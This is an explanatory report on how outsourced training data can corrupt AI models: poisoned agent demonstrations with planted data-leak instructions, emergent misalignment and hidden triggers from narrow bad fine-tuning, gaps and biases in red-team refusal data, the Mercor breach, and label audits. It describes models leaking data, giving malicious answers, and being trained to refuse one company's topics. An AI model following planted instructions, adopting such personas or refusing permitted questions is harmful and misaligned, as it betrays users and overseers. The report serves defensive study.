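An honest vendor could also deliver poisoned recordings. Many developers and vendors record a strong agent doing the tasks, and an outsider can hide instructions in a webpage or tool the agent uses. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by planting instructions to leak data. An ordinary small agent followed the instructions in 17 percent of customer service tasks, and an agent trained on the poisoned recordings followed them in every task.

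The researchers found nearly the same leak rate in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models within that range were no safer. All these attacks assume the agent has a tool that can send data to an outside address, which a careful company might not allow.

### When narrow mistakes spread

Bad demonstrations can also change a model in ways that nobody planned. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious answers, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave none. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way,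 the figure was about 50 percent. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply. Giving code with a hidden flaw to someone who wanted working code suggests an intent to harm.

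Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for a similar explanation inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they report that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects caused broad misbehavior. It also strengthened a pattern of internal activity that was strong when GPT-4o read the speech of morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model caused misbehavior too, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehavior. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and training on wrong advice makes it more likely to write like the bad ones.

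A developer will want to know how much bad data this takes. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, always using 6,000 in total. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, did the same in four subject areas. Two of the three researchers work at Invisible Technologies, which sells training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested their mixtures twice, the second time with instructions to format each answer as Python code.

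| Experiment | Share of bad data | Broad misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, health advice | 25% | Mild |
| Wang and colleagues, code | 75% | Mild |
| Ouyang and colleagues, finance, health and law | Above 75% | Noticeable |
| Ouyang and colleagues, code | Up to 90% | None |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code, ordinary questions | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% of answers (GPT-4o) and 2.1% (GPT-4.1) |
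| Dubiński and colleagues, code, questions with the formatting instruction | 20% | 22% of answers (GPT-4o) and 31% (GPT-4.1) |

The two results for health advice disagree even though both teams used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Part of the gap may arise because Ouyang and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, which would hide occasional misbehavior. Their paper is also inconsistent, because they conclude that dangerous answers rise sharply with only 10 percent bad data, but their charts show no noticeable effect on moral behavior until bad data exceeds 75 percent.

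The last two rows matter more because mixing in good data made the models look safe on ordinary questions, but they still misbehaved when a question resembled the bad data. In effect, the models had a backdoor with a trigger that nobody had chosen. Dubiński and colleagues detected this behavior with as little as 5 percent insecure code in the training data.

Another of their experiments resembles the case of a vendor with one bad team. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no malicious answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who felt bored. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were malicious. A developer who tested this model only on general questions would have missed the problem.

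A vendor would probably lose the contract if 25 percent of its whole delivery were wrong, but a quarter of the answers on one subject could easily be wrong if the vendor has only a few experts on it and they are rushed. The experiments suggest that the damage might then appear mainly around that subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misbehavior, so scattered errors aren't necessarily safer than concentrated ones. The share of bad examples is also a crude measure of the harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower the rate of misbehavior by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which fifth.

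Ordinary human carelessness probably doesn't have the same effect, though. Researchers made nearly all of these datasets by asking a language model to write wrong answers on purpose. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, the model's misbehavior came mostly with incoherent output, which a developer would notice. Tired experts also make mistakes that don't all suggest malice. But subtle errors caused slightly more misbehavior than obvious ones in the OpenAI experiments, and reviewers tend to miss subtle errors.

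When contractors have a chatbot write their demonstrations, the data more closely resembles the model-written data used in laboratory experiments. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case. A model trained on insecure code wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The chatbots that contractors use are presumably not misaligned in this way.

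The newest models may be less susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen narrow sets of bad data and measured eight kinds of misbehavior on other subjects. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models scored between 0.001 and 0.565, and the two most recent scored lowest. But the lowest-scoring model has an unusual design that kept the fine-tuning method from changing much of it, so its score may be weak evidence about newer models in general. The eight questions researchers usually ask can also miss real changes. In this study, models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions but had become more discriminatory.

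The damage seems fairly easy to repair when a developer knows about it. In the OpenAI experiments, 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehavior caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 examples of good behavior, a model still misbehaved in 0.4 percent of its answers when the question came with the formatting instruction.

### What red-team firms deliver

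Red-teaming vendors deliver their annotators' harmful prompts, the model's answers and the verdicts. They may also sort the prompts by type of harm and write the refusal or safer answer the model should have given.

Developers can fine-tune a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, turn the judgments into preference comparisons, as in the harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, or train a separate classifier to screen a chatbot's answers. They can also set aside some of the prompts as a test. A gap in the firm's work could therefore weaken the model, the filter meant to stop its mistakes and the test meant to reveal them. Developers who buy from the same firm may all have the same gap.

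Contractors and their managers can largely choose which harms to probe. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, describes practitioners who reused public datasets and so inherited their harm categories. One said that "most of the data is about illegal suggestions" because these seemed most important and most straightforward.

Targeted red-teaming can fill gaps in a dataset. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a dataset of agents' unsafe actions. The researchers added 512 red-team examples to it, each with a harmless counterpart. The share of cases in the dataset in which an agent failed to report something properly rose 7.9-fold, but the dataset still covered almost no environmental harm.

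The data can also have gaps that nobody intended. Developers often have a model generate refusals to a set of harmful prompts and keep only those that pass a check. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that this removes any prompt that never yields an acceptable refusal. These may well be the prompts the model most needs to learn to refuse.

### A missing category in numbers

Suppose a developer orders 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, spread evenly over ten kinds of harm. The firm delivers 10,000 prompts but covers only nine of the ten, leaving out stealing money from elderly relatives.

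Suppose the model helps with 40 percent of harmful requests of every kind before training. Training lowers this to 2 percent for the nine kinds in the data and to 15 percent for the tenth, because the habit of refusing partly carries over. These figures are invented, and the carry-over is the most uncertain of them. If users' harmful requests are spread evenly over the ten kinds, the trained model helps with 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 percent of them, compared with 2 percent if the firm had delivered data for all ten kinds.

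The kind of harm missing from the data now accounts for 45 percent of all harmful answers, even though the difference looks small. Someone who knows about the gap can get harmful answers much more often than the average rate. If they ask in ten different ways and the attempts are independent, they have an 80 percent chance of getting help at least once, compared with 18 percent for a kind of harm that the data covered.

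If the same firm also wrote the test, the failure rate will look normal, at 2 percent. An independent test with 100 prompts of each kind would show about 15 failures for theft from relatives and 2 for each of the others, a difference that is hard to miss. A developer who looked only at the total would see 33 failures in 1,000 instead of the usual 20, and might attribute the increase to harder prompts.

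The omission is harder to find if it sits inside a category. The firm could deliver 1,000 prompts under "fraud", all about fake emails and online shops, and a count by category would look complete. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives a real example of how counts mislead. A national safety institute in Kenya contributed carefully reviewed test material in Swahili on what AI agents might do wrong, such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Someone who heard about this work could conclude that Swahili safety was in good shape, but it left a gap in data on harmful content and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

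*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends that prompts cover each stage of the route to a harm, in the proportions a real attacker would use, and that the developer consult experts about both. This is a stricter standard than a count of prompts. The paper also allows the developer to withhold the most dangerous requests from outside testers and give them less risky substitutes. Some gaps in coverage are therefore the developer's own choice, and a dishonest contractor could use them to excuse others.

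One OpenAI model shows what can happen when nearly all of this data is missing. For internal research, OpenAI made a version of GPT-4o without the safety prompts and refusals, then rewarded it for answering every request. Wang and colleagues found that this model gave misaligned answers to 7 percent of their test questions, including suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, which OpenAI had not intended. The reward for always answering probably contributed, so the missing refusals can't be the whole explanation.

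### Grading refusals

A red-team firm also judges whether the model handled each prompt properly, and a consistent pattern in these judgments can distort training even if each one looks reasonable. The public dataset WildGuardMix, which developers can use to train safety classifiers, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. About half are refusals, and according to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), the dataset labels all of them unharmful. Training on this data strongly pushes a classifier to treat the wording of a refusal as proof that an answer is safe. The classifier could then approve an answer that opens with an apology but still gives the dangerous instructions. One classifier trained on this data was highly sensitive to refusal phrases. Another dataset, Aegis2, adds 5,200 varied safe answers that explain the danger or offer a different kind of help, so that safety and refusal are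 less closely linked.

A firm that rewards every refusal can also make a chatbot useless on a whole subject. A parent who asks how many painkillers would be dangerous for a toddler needs an answer, but people who want to hurt someone use some of the same words. *Safety for Whom?* argues that harmless examples from the same subject are essential to prevent the model from refusing everything in it. A firm that delivers many harmful prompts about medicines and few harmless ones would teach the model to refuse ordinary questions about them, even if every item in the batch were correct.

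Someone at the firm could deliberately train a model to avoid a subject. Suppose a manager tells annotators to treat questions about one company's product recalls as a defamation risk and mark refusals as correct, but to accept normal answers about its competitors. The trained model would refuse to discuss that company's recalls but would freely discuss its competitors'. A developer who searched the model's answers for biased statements would find none, because the bias would be in which questions it refuses.

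## When the vendor itself is breached, bought or shared

An annotator can tamper only with the items in their own queue. The vendor's systems may hold everyone's items, along with the instructions and the records of who wrote what, so anyone who breaks into those systems or buys the company could tamper with much more. In the spring of 2026, intruders got into the systems of Mercor, one of the largest vendors. The public evidence about that breach concerns only copied data, not changed data.

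### The breach at Mercor

The attack began two steps away from Mercor, with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security holes. The release process for LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services, ran Trivy automatically. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that they had not locked Trivy to a specific version, and that the scanner could read the passwords for publishing new releases. When attackers compromised Trivy, they got those passwords.

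On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library to PyPI, the public store for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions went up at 10:39 UTC and stayed there for about 40 minutes. Their hidden code searched any computer that installed them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent what it found to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own.

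Mercor had installed one of these versions. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to contractors in June, dates the intruder's access from March 24 to March 30 and confirms that the intruder downloaded data. The 40 minutes of exposure led to as much as a week of access because a stolen password works until somebody changes it.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the malicious releases to March 27, but LiteLLM's and Mercor's statements both point to March 24. The mistake may come from another attack in the same campaign. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* cites the security firm Datadog, which traced the campaign from Trivy on March 19 to LiteLLM on March 24 and Telnyx on March 27.

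Mercor publicly confirmed the incident on April 1 (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). By then an extortion gang called Lapsus$ had claimed on its website to have Mercor's data. Researchers link the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, which is thought to have begun working with Lapsus$ (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

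The gang's claims go much further than anything Mercor has confirmed:

| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The intruder downloaded some | Lapsus$ claims as much as four terabytes |
| Contractors | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million people | The first lawsuit puts the number above 40,000 |
| Contents | Personal information | Court filings and the hackers list 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
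| Clients | A "very limited" effect, because many clients work on their own platforms | News reports suggest that clients' methods for selecting and labeling data may have leaked |
| Altered training data | Nothing either way | No claim |

Forty thousand people would be less than 1 percent of Mercor's network, so the company could fairly call them a very limited subset.

Wired reported on April 3, according to Digital Today, that Meta had indefinitely paused all its projects with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI kept its projects running but was investigating whether its proprietary training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI said that no user data had leaked. Anthropic made no public comment at the time, though GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* lists it with OpenAI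 as reviewing its exposure.

Plaintiffs filed the first class action on April 1, and there were at least seven by April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Most of the allegations concern contractors' privacy, but one involves clients' models, which the plaintiffs say Mercor trained on material that other companies may own. Mercor called the suits' claims speculative in a statement quoted in BHRRC's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*.

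Meta later said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor (2026) announced on June 25 that its investigation was complete and that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. The latter claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor did not count Meta.

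### What the intruder could have changed

Most computer systems have separate permissions for copying a file and changing it. Some credentials allow only copying, but the cloud keys and database passwords that the malicious code was built to collect often allow both. Mercor has not said which kind its intruder had. If the stolen credentials allowed changes, the intruder could have done several things that no annotator can.

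An intruder can edit items after honest people have written and reviewed them, so the poisoned items still carry a reliable annotator's name. The intruder can also see the whole dataset when choosing which labels to flip, and that knowledge let the attacker in Kusaka and colleagues' study succeed with fewer flips. They could also reword the labeling guide and, with enough access, rewrite the provenance record to match.

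Mercor was paying its contractors more than $2 million a day at the time, according to TechRepublic. At $100 an hour, that buys 140,000 hours of work between March 24 and March 30, which would be enough for roughly 40,000 expert tasks that take three and a half hours each. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in their experiments with around 100 poisoned demonstrations, which would be one in 400 of those tasks. The real number of tasks within an attacker's reach must have been lower, because many of Mercor's clients keep the work on their own platforms and some of the pay goes to other kinds of work.

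The changes would also have had to reach a developer. Batches a developer had already copied to its own servers were safe. Work contractors submitted during the week of the breach was the most exposed, because no earlier backup existed to compare it with.

A vendor can easily detect this kind of change if it computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of a file changes, when an annotator submits an item and stores the hash on a separate system. If anyone edits the item later, its new hash won't match the stored one. LiteLLM did something similar for its own product after the attack. It computed hashes of earlier releases, compared each release with the original source code and published the results. An outside security team also reviewed its last 20 versions.

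Mercor has published nothing comparable about training data. Its June statement lists an audit of outside software, new credentials, tighter network controls, penetration tests and round-the-clock monitoring. These measures make another break-in harder, but they wouldn't reveal a flipped label in a batch from March. Mercor also says it shared specific findings with each client, so it may have addressed the question of altered data privately. According to press reports, OpenAI investigated whether data had been exposed. No developer appears to have said publicly that it compared that week's deliveries with the originals.

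Tampering still seems unlikely in this case, because an extortion gang makes money by telling its victim what it has, and secretly changing a rubric earns it nothing. An intelligence service with the same credentials would want to leave no sign of its access. Lapsus$ may not have been the only party with access or an interest, since Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, and Lapsus$ began auctioning the data. The public record is therefore better evidence about what Lapsus$ did than about what anyone else may have done.

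Stolen data could also make later tampering easier. An annotator with a copy of a developer's selection criteria would know what its filters reject. Identity documents and interview recordings, if the gang really has them, could help an impostor get hired under an expert's name. Mercor says there is no evidence that anyone has used the personal data fraudulently. A security firm's blog post, Halborn's *The Mercor Hack (April 2026)* (2026), claims that stolen information about Anthropic's naming conventions helped unauthorized people use Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back as too dangerous to release, though even if this is right, they did not change the model.

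### Scale AI's open documents and its new owner

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for clients including Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, and that anyone with the link could edit some of them. An outsider could therefore have changed those documents without breaking in. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

The public's ability to edit some of the documents matters more for training than the leaked secrets, which got most of the attention. If one of the editable documents was a labeling guide, a stranger could have changed a rule, and hundreds of honest annotators might have followed it. There seem to be no reports that anyone did this. Google Docs keeps a history of changes, so Scale could have looked for unexplained edits, although the history doesn't identify editors who weren't signed in.

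In the same month, Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake, and several Scale employees, including its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). This created a conflict of interest, because Scale produced training data for Meta's competitors.

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, citing Reuters, attributes this to rival developers' fears of leaking strategic and technical information, and remarks that "neutrality is now part of the product". OpenAI also left, but the Meta deal can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI had reportedly been winding down its work with Scale for months and relying more on newer firms such as Mercor (Fortune, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025).

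The customers reportedly feared that Meta would learn their plans. In principle, a part-owner could also have a rival's data corrupted, but the risk would make this a bad decision for Meta. People at Scale would have to cooperate, any of them could expose the tampering, and discovery would destroy the value of Meta's investment.

An owner could favor itself more safely than it could poison a rival's data. Suppose Scale had twenty excellent chemists and assigned them all to Meta, while Google's chemistry tasks went to recent graduates. Google would get a worse model even if every label in its data was honest. An outsider would struggle to tell this from ordinary scheduling. Nothing suggests that Scale did this. Still, a developer that uses a rival's vendor has more reason to track the quality of its batches over time than to search them for triggers.

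Confidential knowledge can also move with employees. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee named Ling over trade secrets. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some about strategy for a large customer, and taken them to Mercor. According to Scale, Mercor's lawyer conceded that the files were still on Ling's personal Google Drive and that Ling was working on that customer's account. Scale did not allege any tampering, but someone who knows how a customer checked one vendor's work would know a good deal about how it checks the next vendor's.

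### American vendors with Chinese clients

Several American vendors work for developers in both the United States and China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarizes an estimate in Forbes that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. The estimate is uncertain because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

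The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in November 2026, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, but cautioned that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied among them. It said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold Alibaba simulated environments for training models to write software. Palazzolo reports in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Appen, an older Australian competitor of Scale, also increasingly serves Chinese model builders.

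This was a small business for Mercor, at least. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) relays an American report that about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue came from China. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, so its Chinese revenue was probably about $6 million for the quarter, or $25 million over a year. If both this estimate and the estimate of Chinese spending are right, Mercor received only about a twentieth of that spending. The Information reported that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, which suggests it wants more.

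The political argument is mostly about know-how. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers a report that calls the sales a risk to national security and American technological leadership. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor for its Chinese sales, and that Mercor's chief executive denied it was helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a commentary from the state-run Global Times, presents the pressure on vendors as a sign of American anxiety.

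Tampering rarely comes up in these arguments, but serving both countries could expose a vendor to pressure to tamper. A government in Asia might press a vendor with staff there to influence the data American developers receive, and the US government might press a vendor with US military contracts to do the same with data for Chinese developers. The second looks at least as plausible. Surge AI has held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force while serving Chinese companies, and Mercor reportedly won a US government contract in July 2026. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, has said that vendors wanting government work should not help companies on the Pentagon's blacklist.

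Nobody has reported either kind of interference. Mercor earns almost all its revenue outside China, so it has little reason to risk losing its American clients to benefit a Chinese one. A Chinese developer buying from Mercor can't rely on the same incentive.

Mercor's own tests suggest that a vendor can noticeably change a model with a small amount of data. A guide Mercor published in September describes training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a very large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks that Mercor's specialists had prepared. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. The guide doesn't mention any sale to Alibaba. Mercor's tasks were useful ones, though, and a model may not learn as quickly from poisoned ones.

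### One supplier, several rivals

Developers that leave one labeling vendor often end up at another that also serves their rivals, because there are few large ones. Mercor was one of the firms that gained when OpenAI reduced its work with Scale, and nine months later it had an intruder in its systems. Meta was also a Mercor client, despite its stake in Scale.

Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each use one vendor, and each vendor has a 5 percent chance per year of an intruder getting write access. If all five share a vendor, there is a 5 percent chance that they are all hit in the same year. If each has its own vendor and the breaches are independent, that chance falls to about one in three million, but the chance that at least one is hit rises from 5 to 23 percent. An average of 0.25 developers are hit per year either way, but with a shared vendor they are all hit at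 once, and customers have no unaffected competitor to switch to.

Splitting orders among vendors gives an individual developer only limited protection. With four vendors at the same 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 18.5 percent, though an attacker who breaches one vendor can alter only a quarter of the data. That limit makes flipping preference labels considerably harder. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment the attacker needed to poison 5 percent of all comparisons, which would be 20 percent of one vendor's deliveries. The limit hinders poisoning demonstrations much less if around 100 examples are enough, because a quarter of a large order contains far more than that. A developer worried mainly about demonstrations might therefore be safer with one well-checked vendor than with four lightly checked ones.

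An altered item can reach several developers only if the vendor sells the same product more than once, which does happen. EconoTimes cites ChinaTalk's finding that vendors may adapt or reuse simulated environments, and Forbes's description of standardized datasets for sale to multiple buyers. A flawed scoring rule in one of these environments could reward the same bad behavior in models from competing companies. Work made to one client's specification carries much less of this risk.

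Ready-made data has an advantage too, because several buyers can inspect it. If four developers buy the same poisoned dataset and each has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them will. The others benefit only if that developer or the vendor tells them. Developers compete with one another and keep their training data secret, so buyers can't count on a warning.

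Developers also share testing vendors. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at the three companies had one testing vendor in common. The risks involved outside suppliers and the containment of AI systems during security evaluations, so the incidents are not evidence of altered training data. They do show that three rival developers can depend on the same outside firm without their customers knowing. If a shared tester's results were wrong, by accident or design, all three companies could misjudge their models in the same way.

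### Whether reputation keeps vendors honest

A vendor that serves rival developers has a strong reason to treat them all fairly. If OpenAI caught it spoiling a batch of data, Anthropic and Google would probably leave too. Mercor, for example, earns nearly all its revenue from developers like these. On this view, having competing clients is a safeguard, because no single client can easily persuade the vendor to harm another.

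Developers do punish vendors, and vendors know they can be replaced. Google and OpenAI moved work away from Scale, Meta left Mercor, and 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese model developers have blacklisted suppliers after finding that their data was a mess. Palazzolo describes data-labeling companies as important but not absolutely crucial, since customers have cut their spending on them from time to time.

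But Mercor's punishment was mild. By July, Dina notes, it had told investors that it had at least one offer at twice its pre-breach valuation, and it got that price in November. Investors evidently expected the other developers to stay, and so far they have. Mercor may have deserved that confidence, since it was breached through another party's software and says the effect on clients was very limited. Either way, other vendors would not conclude from this case that one security failure ends a business.

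Concern for reputation also deters only what clients can see. The Mercor breach became public because the attackers advertised it, and newspapers reported Meta's purchase, but nobody would announce a quietly altered batch. A vendor that discovered one would have to choose between warning its client and protecting its name, so the concern for reputation that discourages it from tampering also discourages it from reporting tampering by others. Some suppliers already seem willing to take risks. 虎嗅网 relays reports of vendors selling machine-generated data with an expert's endorsement, and of offers of equity to win business.

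A vendor's reputation also doesn't restrain people who have no stake in it, such as an annotator on a two-week project or an intruder. Concern for reputation is most likely to deter the vendor's owners and senior managers, who have the most to lose and could also do the most damage.

People at a data-labeling vendor have less to lose when the company is failing. In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama, a data-labeling firm, was closing and selling its assets. A developer that finds a suspicious pattern in old training data needs the vendor's provenance record to learn who produced the data. If the vendor has closed, the record may belong to whoever bought the assets, or it may no longer exist. Developers can avoid this by requiring a copy of the record with every delivery.

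## What audit samples of labels can and cannot find

A developer can recheck part of every delivery of labels before training on it. Manufacturers do the same with parts they buy in bulk. In this method, called acceptance sampling, the buyer inspects a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to the number of defects. This works well when any inspector can recognize a defect, but less well for preference labels, because a careful auditor will often disagree with an honest label.

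### Fifty altered labels in a random sample

In the earlier example, a partisan group changed 50 labels in a set of 100,000 comparisons. If the developer randomly selects 5 percent of the comparisons for a second opinion, each altered label has a 95 percent chance of being left out. The chance that all 50 are left out is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the audit has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one altered label. On average, it will include 2.5.

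Recognizing the altered labels is the hard part. If two honest annotators disagree on 25 percent of comparisons, the auditor will dispute about 1,250 of the 5,000 labels even when nobody has tampered with any. The altered labels in this example don't raise that number, because the group changed labels only on pairs that divide honest annotators evenly. The auditor will dispute an altered label half the time, as often as they would dispute an honest label on the same pair.

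Sabotage shows up more clearly, because the auditor will dispute about 75 percent of labels reversed at random. But chance alone moves the number of disputes in an honest sample of this size by about 31 either way. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the dispute count would reveal the sabotage in four audits out of five only if the saboteur reversed at least about 3,000 of the 100,000 labels, 60 times as many as the partisan group changed. Random clicking has half the effect per label, so it would take about 6,000 careless labels to be detected as often.

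Even this assumes that the developer knows the honest disagreement rate to well within 1.5 percentage points, because 3,000 reversed labels raise the rate by only that much.

### How often honest annotators agree

Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who click at random will still agree on some items. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If there are two possible answers and both annotators choose each one half the time, p_e is 0.5, so agreement on 75 percent of items gives a kappa of 0.5.

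Kappa misleads when nearly all items deserve the same verdict, as they may in red-team data from a well-behaved model. *PairPref* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 99.5 percent of 200 items but had a kappa of 0.000. This happens when one annotator gives the same verdict every time and the other departs from it once. *SpecEval* (2025) had low kappas because most of the answers it judged were compliant, so it compared kappas with one another and gave little weight to their absolute values.

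The best-known agreement rates for preference labels come from three older papers. OpenAI published two of them, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic published the third, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Among newer papers, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) had two of its authors compare chatbot answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare long research reports, and *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people judge replies in emotional conversations.

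| Work | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with one another | 72% | Not reported |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers with one another | 72.6% | Not reported |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | Not reported |
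| *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* | Two researchers | 78.0% | 0.527 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Three experts per comparison | 71.4% | 0.412 |
| *AttuneBench* | Three raters, in pairs | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the subject. For the research reports, kappa was about 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts. Screening annotators doesn't necessarily raise agreement. The InstructGPT labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a second group who had not taken it. People also don't reliably agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, though the test covered only 75 comparisons. So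 a developer can't learn much by asking a suspected annotator to redo a batch.

Most of this disagreement is honest. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several labels per comparison and found that annotators disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. It traced more than 75 percent of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. If the 1,250 disputed labels in the audit had similar causes, an auditor who investigated them all would spend most of the time on questions of taste.

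Some vendors and developers report much higher agreement, but they often calculate it after removing the labels that disagree. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the company dropped annotators it considered untrustworthy and kept only the three most similar labels out of as many as five. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for the successor dataset, after similar filtering and after discarding comparisons with large disagreements.

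Kappa is poor evidence that annotators were careful if it is calculated after filtering five labels down to the three most similar. If five annotators choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will choose the same answer, so the three labels that are kept will always match. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, and filtering may well improve the data, since it removes a lone saboteur's label when everyone else agrees.

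### Testing people instead of items

If the vendor has more than one person label some items, the developer can count how often each annotator disagrees with the others. Someone who reverses one label in ten at random will disagree with honest colleagues on 30 percent of items instead of 25. Detecting this difference takes about 480 double-labeled items per person, if the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest annotator and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a dishonest one. With 1,000 honest annotators, this test wrongly flags about 50 people. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent cuts that to about one, but raises the requirement to about 1,190 double-labeled items per person.

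A labeler who reverses every choice is much easier to catch. They disagree with honest colleagues about 75 percent of the time, and 15 double-labeled items are enough to detect this even at the stricter rate.

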